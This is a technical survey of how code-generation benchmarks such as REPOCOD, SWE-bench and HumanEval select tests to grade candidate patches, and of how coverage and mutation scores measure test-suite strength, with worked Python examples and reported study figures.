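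A syntax error in the generated function prevents Python from loading the file that contains it, so some of the skipped tests would fail if they were run. Skipping them doesn't change the grade, because the tests that reach the function need the same file and fail too.

A candidate that rewrites only the function's body can still change state outside it. It might reset the random number generator, switch the working directory or alter a list that other code uses. The tests that call the function may all pass while a later test that never calls it fails, so a full run would reject the candidate but a run of only the relevant tests would accept it. Such a candidate is arguably wrong, but a full run would catch it only if a test that depends on the changed state happened to run afterwards.

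The failures described here that change a grade are all false accepts, except for the missing account file and the missing helper function. Benchmark builders could estimate how common false accepts are by running the full suite only on candidates that passed the relevant tests and counting how many fail. None of the ten models that Liang and colleagues tested in 2024 solved more than 30% of the tasks, so for any of those models this check would have needed fewer than a third of the runs in a full evaluation, though it would need more for a stronger model.

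### How developers' tools compare

Most of these problems also affect regression test selection. Rothermel and Harrold's proof requires the conditions to stay the same, which rules out leftover files and changes in test order. They also point out that a change can affect a test that runs none of the altered statements. In Fortran, for example, storing a variable in 8 bytes instead of 16 can make a program fail even if the rest of its code is unchanged. Their method handles this by treating declarations as part of the code that a test runs.

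Similarly, Python computes a function's default argument values when it loads the file, so a candidate that changes the function's first line could affect tests that never call the function. A grader can avoid this by keeping the original first line and taking only the body from the model.

Later tools often track whole files, which is simpler. Ekstazi, a tool for Java, records which files each test uses and reruns the test if any of them changes. In the bank account example, this approach would rerun a test that only makes deposits after any edit to `withdraw`, because both functions are in the same file. In a benchmark, it would select the same tests for every function in a file.

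*More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how many tests such tools could have skipped. The study extended Ekstazi and another tool, STARTS, to consider whether an edit can change what the program does, and tried them on 1,150 versions of 23 projects. The extended tools selected 41.7% fewer tests than Ekstazi and 31.8% fewer than STARTS, with no loss of safety. Testing time fell by less, 33.7% and 28.7% respectively. REPOCOD also shows a larger saving in tests than in time.

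Skipping a useful test may have more lasting effects in a benchmark than in software development. A development team can run the full suite overnight or before a release and find faults the shorter runs missed. A benchmark may use the same reduced list for every model, so any gap in that list affects every published score.

### What it costs to build the map

Rothermel and Harrold cite Leung and White's rule that selecting tests is worthwhile only if it takes less work than running the tests it leaves out. They add that for small functions with few tests, running everything may take less work. HumanEval fits this description, since most of its problems have fewer than ten tests.

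For REPOCOD, failure insertion means running a project's full suite once for each of the 980 functions, plus one initial run for each of the 11 projects. This is about as much work as grading one candidate per task with every test. If the reported hours cover one candidate per task, building the map takes roughly 217 hours, not counting the tracing. The true figure could be lower or higher, because failing tests may stop early or spend time printing errors. Each later evaluation saves 216.9 − 22.6 = 194.3 hours, so the total time saved exceeds the time spent building the map partway through the second evaluation.

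The savings grow with each pass over the benchmark. Liang and colleagues tested ten models and used three methods of choosing which project code to show them, and trying every combination takes 30 passes. Those passes would take about 6,500 hours with every test, or about 900 hours with only the relevant tests, including the time to build the map. Testing 200 candidates per task, the number Chen and colleagues drew for HumanEval, would take almost five years on one machine with every test and about six months with only the relevant ones.

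The *REPOCOD* dataset, which the group publishes under the name lt-asset, includes the path to each task's relevant tests, so other researchers don't have to build the map again. The map also stays valid because the benchmark uses a fixed copy of each project. In ordinary development, the record of which code each test runs goes out of date as the code changes. Rothermel and Harrold suggest updating it while programmers are still working on the next version, so that it's ready when the release deadline is near and testing time is short.

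The map might take less computation to build if the inserted line recorded each call instead of failing. Pytest stores the name of the current test in an environment variable, which new processes normally inherit. If every function began by writing its own name and that variable's value to a file, one run per project could produce the map for all its functions. The map would include most calls made through separate processes, as well as calls from tests that expect an error, which might still pass when a failure is inserted. Failure insertion can find a test that depends on a function only through data an earlier test saved, but this method would miss it.

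*RepoST* (2025) avoids running the project's tests at all. It copies a function and the code it depends on into a separate script and tests the function there. A language model writes equivalence tests, as in R2E. If a script fails to run, a model repairs it, with instructions to keep at least three assertions, cover the function's main branches and not test log messages or printed output. The grader then runs only one short script for each candidate. However, this leaves out the developers' own tests, including those that would show whether the new function still works with the code that calls it.

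## Choosing tests by the files a human patch changed

REPOCOD can skip most of a project's tests because every candidate rewrites the same function. Other benchmarks give the model a whole project and a description of a problem, and let it edit any file. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) established this format with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects.

Each task comes from the history of a project on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer who resolves an issue submits the changes as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can then merge. Jimenez and colleagues kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that came with the developer's fix. It returns a patch, which is a list of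 lines to add and remove.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

A script splits each pull request in two. Changes to files with words such as "tests" or "testing" in their paths become the test patch. All other changes become the gold patch, which serves as the reference solution. The test command consists of the project's usual test program and the paths of the files in the test patch. If a pull request changed only one test file, the command could be:

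```
pytest tests/test_withdraw.py
```

This runs every test in the file, including old ones that the pull request left alone.

Jimenez and colleagues run the command twice for each task, first on the old code with the test patch applied, then with the gold patch added as well. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are fail-to-pass tests, which check whether a candidate resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests, which check whether the candidate breaks something that worked before. The grader ignores any test that fails with the gold patch.

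To grade a candidate, the grader applies the test patch and the candidate to the old code and runs the same command. The candidate resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the output counts as failed, so a candidate cannot pass because a crash kept a failing test from running.

The average task has 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass. A few tasks with thousands of tests raise these averages. Most tasks (60%) have only one fail-to-pass test, and the median number of additional tests is 51.

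### What the rule saves and what it assumes

Running only the changed test files saves a lot of time. SWE-bench tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library, have an average of 213 tests each. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,700 tests in the full suite, averaged over eight tasks from another benchmark. For Matplotlib, a plotting library, the figures are 245 and about 8,200. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), a full suite can take more than half an hour per issue. At half an hour each, grading one candidate for each of 500 tasks would take 250 hours on one machine.

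The rule also needs no tracing or call graph, because the developer has already picked the files. Developers usually keep tests of related functions together, so the old tests in a changed file are likely to be relevant too. TDD-Bench, a benchmark of test writing, uses a narrower rule and runs only the tests that the pull request added or changed. Grading patches this way would remove most of the pass-to-pass tests.

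SWE-bench's rule relies on a wrong candidate failing at least one test in the changed files. Tests in other files may also run the functions that the developer edited, but the rule excludes them. Gold patches edit an average of three functions, in projects with an average of about 3,000 files, so the candidate may also edit different functions from the developer.

Suppose that users of the bank account program report that `withdraw(-5)` adds money to an account. The developer adds a check to `withdraw` that raises a `ValueError`, along with a test in `test_withdraw.py` that expects this error. A candidate puts the check in `record` instead, which both `withdraw` and `deposit` call:

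```
def record(self, kind, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
    self.history.append((kind, amount))
```

The new test passes, because withdrawing −5 now raises the right error. (It does so only after changing the balance, which is a second bug.) But the project allows deposits of zero, and `test_deposit.py` has a test for them:

```
def test_zero_deposit():
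    account = Account()
    account.deposit(0)
    assert account.history == [("in", 0)]
```

The candidate would fail this test, but the grader never runs it. Tracing which tests reach the developer's change would also miss it, because the test never calls `withdraw`.

REPOCOD's argument for skipping tests requires every candidate to differ from the reference solution only in the body of one known function. When candidates can edit anything, the tests that matter depend on the candidate. Let E be the set of existing functions that a candidate edits. Let F be the fail-to-pass tests and P the pass-to-pass tests, counting every test in the project. By the same argument as for REPOCOD, a test in P that reaches no function in E will still pass. The tests to run are therefore

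F ∪ {t ∈ P : t reaches a function in E}

For the candidate above, E contains only `record`, so the set includes the zero-deposit test. For the developer's patch, E contains only `withdraw`, so the set leaves that test out.

A trace of the old code is again enough to find these tests, with some exceptions. Suppose a savings account class inherits `withdraw` from `Account`, and a candidate gives it its own `withdraw` method. Tests that withdraw from savings accounts will now run the new method, but the trace doesn't link them to the change because the candidate edited no existing function. The trace can also miss tests affected by changes to settings files or to code outside any function.

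### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) measured how many wrong candidates pass because of this rule. It used SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed SWE-bench problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. It examined the accepted patches of three issue-solving tools: CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

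For each accepted patch, Wang and colleagues ran all the project's test files, once with that patch and once with the gold patch. They looked for tests that passed with the gold patch but failed with the tool's patch. They ran each of these tests 20 times with the gold patch to filter out flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. They also excluded patches that failed only tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on spaces at the end of a line.

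| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed other developer tests | Reported resolution rate | Corrected rate | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% | 5.2 |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% | 4.6 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% | 3.8 |

The three tools stay in the same order, but all their scores were too high.

The percentages in the third column are shares of the accepted patches. The formula for the observed pass rate instead uses a, the share of wrong candidates that the tests accept, and the table gives a lower limit for it. CodeStory failed to resolve 189 tasks. If all of those attempts were wrong, and the 26 patches were the only wrong ones accepted, a would be 26/(26 + 189), or about 12%. The same calculation gives about 10% for Learn-by-interact and 7% for OpenHands. The true value is higher if some rejected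 patches were correct or if more of the accepted ones were wrong. Tests that Wang and colleagues generated later in the study point to more wrong patches among those accepted.

These limits depend on the 68 patches being wrong. An old test can check an unimportant detail, so a few of the patches may be acceptable. Twenty reruns will also miss some flaky tests, because one that fails in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of passing all twenty. However, the failed tests were in files that the pull request had not touched, so they were already in the code the tools received. The tools could have run these tests, but not the hidden ones, before submitting a patch.

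One of CodeStory's 26 failures was on django-13279, an issue in the web framework Django. It concerns session data, the information that a site keeps about a visitor between page requests. Django encodes this data as text and decodes it later. The requested change was for Django to use its older encoding when the `DEFAULT_HASHING_ALGORITHM` setting is `sha1`. CodeStory's patch passed the tests in the files that the pull request had changed, but it failed another developer test, which exercises `_legacy_decode`, the existing function for reading the older format. Wang and colleagues infer that the patch's encoder was incompatible with this decoder.

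### Running the full suite

The most direct remedy is to run every test, and several benchmarks do. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages other than Python, runs the full suite three times when building a task: on the old code, with the test patch, and with both patches. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) notes that the ready-made environments for Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, a similar benchmark, run the entire suite. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which draws on recent issues, runs the project's suite on each candidate, and compares the results with the two lists.

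In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collected 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, mainly for training models. They always run the full suite when validating a task, because it covers more code and helps detect unintended side effects. They also run each task three times and drop it if any test's result changes.

Running the full suite takes little compute if the project is small. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) sets 199 tasks on a single numerical computing library, which has 160 to 280 test functions depending on the version. A candidate must pass all of these, plus any tests that the model adds. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the seven agents tested, broke existing tests in 16% of tasks, compared with 27% for Opus 4.6, so pass-to-pass tests still catch many errors by recent models. These percentages include candidates that would have failed anyway, so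 they are not comparable with the 7% to 8% that Wang and colleagues found among accepted patches.

In larger projects, a bigger suite takes longer to run and also contains more tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the candidate. Deng, Liu and colleagues ran each suite five times in random order and removed every test that failed at least once. This reduced the average number of tests from 36,842 to 25,329 for SciPy, a scientific computing library, and from 13,148 to 1,744 for Transformers, a machine-learning library. The two lists already exclude tests that always fail, but a flaky test can get onto them and later cause a correct candidate to be rejected.

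A grader can save some time by running the changed test files first and the full suite only for candidates that pass them. The grade is the same, because one failure rejects a candidate. For the three tools that Wang and colleagues studied, this would take 877 full runs instead of up to 1,500. The saving shrinks as models improve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives 80.9% as the best score at the time, which means about four in five candidates would need the full run.

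### Using a wider fixed list

A benchmark can also choose a larger set of tests once and use it for every candidate. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) did this for 498 tasks in which a model must make existing code faster without changing its behavior. The original pull requests changed no tests, so SWE-bench's rule would have selected none. Ma and colleagues instead ran each project's test suite, recorded which lines each test executed, and added links from static analysis. They kept the tests that overlapped with the expert's patch, whichever file they were in.

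An overlap can be a shared line, function, class or module. In the bank account example, the list would probably include the zero-deposit test, because it uses the same class as `withdraw`. The list could still miss tests of a different module that only the candidate edited. This could well happen in SWE-fficiency, since Ma and colleagues found that models often fail to locate the places the experts improved.

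SWE-Bench Pro also uses a fixed list, but a narrower one. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Human reviewers removed fail-to-pass tests that were irrelevant to the task description or too broad. Each task's data names the test files to run. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Pro* page shows the data for one task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, and it lists three files. The developer's test patch changed two of them, and the test names suggest that the third loads one of those two, so the selection for this task is almost the same as SWE-bench's.

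Candidate patches could differ more from the developer's edits in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench. SWE-Bench Pro's gold patches change an average of 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench, so a model has more ways to solve a task differently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also reports, among other faults, that some SWE-Bench Pro tests check too little.

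### Choosing tests for each candidate

None of these benchmarks selects existing tests according to what the candidate changed. PerfAgent, a system by Deng, Liu and colleagues, does this, but to improve code rather than grade it. Each time the model submits a patch, PerfAgent runs the affected tests and returns any failures so the model can try again. It finds the tests with pytest-testmon, a pytest add-on that records which code each test runs and, after an edit, selects the tests that ran the edited code.

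On SWE-fficiency tasks, this reduced the number of tests by 47% to 98%, depending on the project. For scikit-learn, the average patch needed 271 of 14,693 tests. For pandas, a data-analysis library, it needed 31,666 of 164,893. The standard deviation for pandas was 48,220, larger than the average, so the computation needed for grading would vary greatly from one candidate to the next. Selecting tests this way saves little when a patch edits a function that most of the library uses.

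Deng, Liu and colleagues write that this selection misses no regressions, but their figures from GSO, another code optimization benchmark, cast doubt on this. In GSO, 59% of the expert patches change code in languages other than plain Python, such as C or Rust. Pytest-testmon selects tests using a record of the Python lines each test runs, so it may miss a test that depends on an edited C function. It selected none of the six tests for the llama-cpp project, and an average of one out of 125 for tokenizers, which is largely in Rust. Some of the tests it skipped may have been ones that should have run.

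Selection is difficult even in pure Python. *Names Are All You Need* (2026) explains that call graphs can miss affected tests because Python's variables have no fixed types, while tracking whole files selects too many tests. The paper's tool, NameRTS, follows the names in each test to the code they could refer to, and uses records of earlier runs to discard unlikely links. It skipped 69.9% of test files on average. BabelRTS, an older tool that tracks files, selected all the affected tests for only 76.6% of code changes. If candidates resembled those changes, a grader using BabelRTS would omit relevant tests for almost one candidate in four.

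The job is easier for a benchmark than for these tools because the benchmark's copy of each project never changes. One traced run of the full suite per task would produce a map that works for every later candidate.

Agents that fix issues also choose tests for their own patches, but mostly with a language model. Agentless, for example, records which tests pass before the change, uses a model to pick those related to the edited code, and rejects the patch if any of them now fails. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the model can leave out a test that would have caught an error, or include an unrelated one that causes a correct patch to be rejected. An agent can recover from such a mistake by trying again, but in a benchmark the mistake would directly affect the score.

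*SWE-Cycle* (2026) comes closest to grading each candidate with its own tests, but it does this by writing new ones. Its grader is an agent that reads the candidate and the gold patch, and adds tests if the existing ones seem insufficient. It added tests in 34.6% of evaluations of the full task, which includes setting up the project, fixing the issue and writing tests. In one case, the code had to delete a user's profile images along with the account. The candidate deleted only the current image, while the gold patch also deleted older ones. The grader wrote a test that created several images and then deleted the account, which left three files behind.

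Writing new tests for each candidate can catch errors that no existing test covers, but one candidate may fail a test that was never run on another candidate for the same task. Selecting existing tests for each candidate avoids this problem if the selection is safe, because every skipped test would have passed anyway.

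## What coverage says about a set of tests, and what it leaves out

Safely skipping tests preserves the full suite's grade, but the full suite may be weak, so benchmark builders need a way to judge how thorough it is. The usual measure is coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. A more demanding one is the mutation score, the share of deliberately planted errors that the tests catch.

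### Three measures for one function

The function below calculates a bank's withdrawal fee. The fee is 0 for members and 2 for everyone else, plus 1 if the amount is over 100.

```
def fee(amount, member):
    cost = 2
    if member:
        cost = 0
    if amount > 100:
        cost = cost + 1
    return cost

def test_large():
    assert fee(200, True) == 1

def test_small():
    assert fee(50, True) == 0
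```

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. The body of `fee` has six lines and `test_large` runs all of them, so line coverage is 100%.

Branch coverage counts the outcomes of conditions instead. The function has two conditions, and each can be true or false, which makes four outcomes. `test_large` makes both conditions true, and `test_small` makes the second one false. Neither test uses a non-member, so the first condition is never false and branch coverage is 75%. Line coverage doesn't reveal this gap, because no line runs only for non-members.

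The mutation score comes from mutation testing, which runs the tests on slightly altered copies of the function. Researchers call these copies mutants, and a test that fails on a mutant kills it. Here is one mutant for each line of `fee`:

| Mutant | Original line | Changed line | `fee(200, True)`, should be 1 | `fee(50, True)`, should be 0 | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cost = 2` | `cost = 3` | 1 | 0 | no |
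| 2 | `if member:` | `if not member:` | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | `cost = 0` | `cost = 1` | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | `if amount > 100:` | `if amount >= 100:` | 1 | 0 | no |
| 5 | `cost = cost + 1` | `cost = cost - 1` | −1 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | `return cost` | `return 0` | 0 | 0 | yes |

The two tests kill four of the six mutants, a mutation score of 67%. A third test, `fee(50, False) == 2`, would raise branch coverage to 100% and kill mutant 1. Mutant 4 would still survive, because it differs from the original only for a withdrawal of exactly 100.

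Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, if amounts are always whole numbers, changing `> 100` to `>= 101` creates an equivalent mutant. A fair score leaves these mutants out, but no program can identify them all. Researchers often assume that any mutant that survives the developers' full suite is equivalent. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) made this assumption for five Java projects, excluding 35% of the mutants in one project and 0.4% in another. The paper acknowledges that this method tends to exclude too many.

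### Why full coverage can miss a wrong program

Benchmark builders measure coverage on the reference solution. The result depends on the reference's code and the test inputs, but not on the expected results or the candidates. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that the expected results are correct or that the tests run all of a candidate's code.

The `fee` example shows the first gap. If both tests called the function without asserting anything, line coverage would still be 100% and branch coverage 75%, but the mutation score would fall to zero because none of the six mutants crashes. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) notes that even a whole test suite with no checks can reach 100% coverage.

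The second gap arises because a candidate may go wrong on inputs that the reference doesn't treat separately. Suppose that the reference solution for `common`, the function from HumanEval's problem 58, were this single line:

```
return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

The reference solution contains no conditions, so any test that calls it executes all of it. One test with two empty lists would give full coverage, yet it would accept a candidate that always returns an empty list. ChatGPT's answer to this problem sorts some sets of numbers correctly and others wrongly. The reference runs the same code for all of them, so no coverage target would lead a tester to try `[6, 8, 1]`.

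A mutant might lead a tester to try other numbers. Removing a function call is a common mutation, and if this line lost its call to `sorted` but still converted the set to a list, it would make almost the same mistake as ChatGPT. The mutant would return the right answer for `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, so that test wouldn't kill it.

Measuring coverage on each candidate as well would help catch some errors. If a candidate for `fee` charged a special rate above 1,000 that nobody had asked for, the tests would not run that line, and the grader could flag it. But if a candidate omits a case, there is no unexecuted line to flag. Coverage also would not flag ChatGPT's answer to problem 58, which has no conditions, so any test covers it fully.

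HumanEval's tests have high coverage but still accept wrong answers. Le Hai and colleagues report that the tests have a line coverage of 99.43%. Yet when Liu and colleagues graded GPT-4's answers with many more tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, or from 145 accepted answers to 125 out of 164 problems.

High coverage can also hide an error in the reference itself. Problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid, and the original reference solution contained these lines:

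```
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for any day after the 30th, whatever the month. The reference solution therefore rejected 31 December 1999. Tests for 15 April and 31 April would cover both outcomes of the condition, and the reference solution would pass both. HumanEval's own tests did not expose the error, which Liu and colleagues found with a generated input.

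Stricter kinds of coverage narrow this gap but don't close it. Modified condition coverage requires a test for every combination of the simple conditions inside a decision, and the aviation industry uses a similar rule for its most critical software. Here it would require a test with a day after the 30th in a month outside the list. A tester could meet that requirement with 31 December and find the error, or with 31 February and miss it, because the code should reject that date.

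Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test ran the line `cost = 0`, a candidate could charge members any fee and still pass. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find parts of a program that need more tests, but not as a quality target.

### Generating tests to raise coverage

RepoExec, a benchmark of 355 Python functions from real projects by Le Hai and colleagues, uses coverage as the measure of whether its tests are good enough. Language models wrote all the tests.

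In the first round, the open model CodeLlama reads the reference solution and writes assertions, and the builders take the first 20. A program removes those that have syntax errors or never call the function, then runs the rest on the reference. If a test fails only because its expected value is wrong, a tool called the Assertion Fixer replaces that value with the reference's output. The builders also run each test ten times to find those whose results vary.

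In the second round, GPT-3.5 receives the function and its existing tests, with instructions to write more tests that increase coverage and try unusual inputs. The new tests go through the same checks. Finally, the builders drop any function whose tests cover less than 40% of its lines.

The second round raised average line coverage from 92.46% to 96.25%. It also lowered the models' pass@1 scores by over 5%, so the new tests caught wrong programs that had passed the first set. It is unclear how much of this drop was due to the higher coverage. The finished benchmark averages 99 tests per function, and many of the added tests probably run lines that earlier tests had already covered, where they can catch new mistakes without changing the coverage figure.

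The 40% coverage minimum is lenient, since a ten-line function can stay in the benchmark even if no test runs six of its lines. The high average coverage suggests that few functions are close to the minimum.

Recorded values share a weakness with R2E's equivalence tests, since any error in the reference becomes part of the tests. Suppose that a model had written this correct test for the date function:

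```
assert valid_date("12-31-1999") == True
```

With HumanEval's original reference solution, the Assertion Fixer would have changed `True` to `False`. The test would then reject every correct candidate, with no change in coverage. When a model and a reference give different answers, either could be wrong, or the description could be unclear, but the fixer always uses the reference's answer. A person could check these cases before the tool overwrites the assertions, which would take far less work than checking every test.

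### Keeping the tests that matter

Liu and colleagues compared coverage with two other ways of choosing tests. They had expanded HumanEval to an average of 764 tests per problem, using inputs written by ChatGPT and automatic variations on them, and were looking for a much smaller set that would be almost as strict.

Their method starts from a list of requirements, such as "take this branch" or "kill this mutant". Let T be the full set of tests and T′ the reduced set. The reduced set must meet every requirement that the full set meets:

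for every requirement r, if some t ∈ T meets r, then some t′ ∈ T′ meets r

Finding the smallest set of tests that meets every requirement is the set cover problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Liu and colleagues use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the test that meets the most remaining requirements until none are left.

The fee function is small enough to do this by hand. These are four possible tests, with the mutants numbered as before:

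| Test | Outcomes covered | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| A: `fee(200, True) == 1` | member; over 100 | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| B: `fee(50, True) == 0` | member; not over 100 | 2, 3 |
| C: `fee(50, False) == 2` | non-member; not over 100 | 1, 2, 6 |
| D: `fee(100, True) == 0` | member; not over 100 | 2, 3, 4 |

If the requirements are branches, each of the four tests covers two outcomes, so greedy selection can start with any of them. If it starts with A, it adds C and is finished. If it starts with B, it needs both A and C, so it doesn't always find the smallest set. If the requirements are mutants, it starts with A, then adds C for mutant 1 and D for mutant 4. D is the only test of a withdrawal of exactly 100, but it adds nothing to branch coverage once B or C is in the set.

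Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of requirement: branches of the reference, mutants of the reference, and wrong answers that language models had already given. For the third kind, they used leave-one-out validation, grading each model with tests chosen using only other models' wrong answers. If they had included a model's own wrong answers, the reduced set would by construction have rejected the same answers as the full set, and comparing the two sets would have been uninformative.

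Every reduced set also included HumanEval's original tests. The table shows the results for GPT-4, which gave one answer per problem. The last column converts the scores into numbers of problems.

| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's score | Extra answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval's original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% | – |
| Plus tests chosen for branches | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Plus tests chosen for mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
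| Plus tests chosen for wrong answers | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| Plus tests chosen for all three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full expanded set | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

The branch requirement added only 1.7 tests per problem because the original tests already covered almost everything. Those tests found a fifth of the wrong answers that the full set found.

Selecting tests by mutants added almost the same number of tests as selecting them by branches but exposed more than twice as many wrong answers, so the difference comes from which tests were added. This advantage did not extend to most other models. Of the 19 models compared, selecting by mutants led to a lower score than selecting by branches for four, a higher score for three and the same score for twelve.

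Choosing tests that catch other models' wrong answers worked by far the best. This added more tests, about four per problem, but found 16 of the 20 errors. It works because language models often make the same mistakes, while mutants are mechanical changes to code that may not resemble those mistakes.

The drawback is that a new model may make errors that no earlier model made. For 14 of the 19 models, the set chosen for all three requirements gave the same score as the full set. The largest gaps, three problems each, were for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, by far the strongest models in the comparison. Weaker models probably fail in cruder ways, so their wrong answers may be a poor guide to a stronger model's mistakes. A benchmark using this method would need to keep collecting wrong answers from newer models.

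### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes tested this by drawing random subsets of the developers' tests for each of five projects. They made 1,000 subsets of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), 31,000 in all, and measured each subset's coverage and mutation score.

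Coverage and mutation score were clearly related across test sets of all sizes, but the correlation was only low to moderate among sets of the same size. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that much of the link came from size, because a larger set both runs more code and kills more mutants. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the mutation score no better than line coverage.

Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which disputes this way of controlling for size. The paper contrasts the 2014 result with another 2014 study, which compared the actual test suites of 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation between line coverage and mutation score.

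They argue that test suite size should not be treated as a separate cause and held constant. Developers add tests to reach some goal, such as testing each function, so the number of tests depends on how much they want to cover. Large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage are rare in practice. Random sets of a fixed size therefore don't represent real suites well.

In data on 231 real faults, sets of tests with higher coverage were more likely to find the fault. Sets chosen to kill all the mutants did better than sets chosen for full coverage, but they were much larger, so the comparison doesn't show which criterion is better for choosing tests.

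The relationship between coverage and fault detection may also depend on how high coverage is. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites work by Chekam and colleagues in which fault detection rose significantly only once coverage reached a high level. But near 100%, coverage can no longer separate good suites from bad ones. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites had line coverage close to 100%, but their mutation scores varied widely and were only weakly correlated with coverage (0.11). Benchmark suites such as HumanEval's also have coverage near 100%.

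*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the earlier work with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. A test counted as finding a bug if it passed on the fixed method and failed on the buggy one.

When the models wrote tests from the fixed code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also found more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. That correlation rests on only 13 points, and some models account for two of them because they ran in two modes. When Zhao and colleagues compared groups of suites from the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2. Holding the number of tests constant made little difference to either result. Coverage could therefore help a benchmark builder decide which model should write the tests, but would be a poor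 guide to which problems have weak tests.

When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage was a weak guide even for comparing models. One of the methods, `StringUtils.equals`, should return true for two pieces of text with the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types of object. The buggy version returned false for such a pair, and a model that read it wrote a test requiring false. RepoExec's recorded values have the same problem, except that here the model itself copied the error into the test.

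*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program give a different output from the correct one. It detects the fault only if the test's expected value also shows that the output is wrong.

The researchers collected 6,066 faulty programs from five language models, choosing faults that few tests trigger. A model then wrote tests for the faulty programs, and the researchers drew sets of those tests that matched the full pool's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

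| Measure that the tests had to match | Faults triggered |
|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

All three kinds of test set detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, mostly because the expected values were wrong. A grader with a correct reference solution can avoid most of this problem by comparing a candidate's full output with the reference's, which will reveal any fault that an input triggers. The figures in the table are more relevant to such a grader, which would still miss roughly two thirds of these faults because no input triggered them.

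These faults were unusually hard to catch because Hamidi and colleagues discarded 43,272 of their initial 73,785 faulty programs as too easy. The rates are therefore a poor guide to typical wrong candidates. They are more relevant to strong models, if the mistakes those models still make tend to be subtle.

### Judging tests by the errors they catch

Some recent benchmarks have models write tests and use mutants to grade those tests. *TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) reports both coverage and mutation score for test suites written for files from large Python projects. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, reached 35.2% coverage and a mutation score of 18.8%. These results also matter for grading code, because benchmarks such as RepoExec depend on tests written by models.

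*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. A coding agent must write a complete test suite for a command-line program from a detailed written specification, without seeing the program. The benchmark has 165 programs with an average of 74 mutants each.

Another agent creates each mutant by taking one requirement from the specification and changing the program's logic to break it, whereas the mutants in the fee example come from changing operators by rule. Such a mutant can represent a mistake in a case that has no separate branch in the reference. Egashira and colleagues also refined the mutants so that each would break as little else as possible, and for 73% of them, exactly one test in the reference suite kills the mutant. An agent's suite has to test the broken requirement to detect the change.

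Claude Opus 5, the best of the six agents tested, killed 55.5% of the mutants, and GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%. Most of their tests were valid, meaning they passed on the reference program (96.1% for Opus and 94.3% for Astra). A suite can therefore contain few incorrect tests and still miss nearly half of the planted errors. Programs that these two agents wrote from the same specifications passed over 90% of the reference tests.

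Unclear specifications do not seem to explain the low mutation scores. When Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program while writing its tests, the share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

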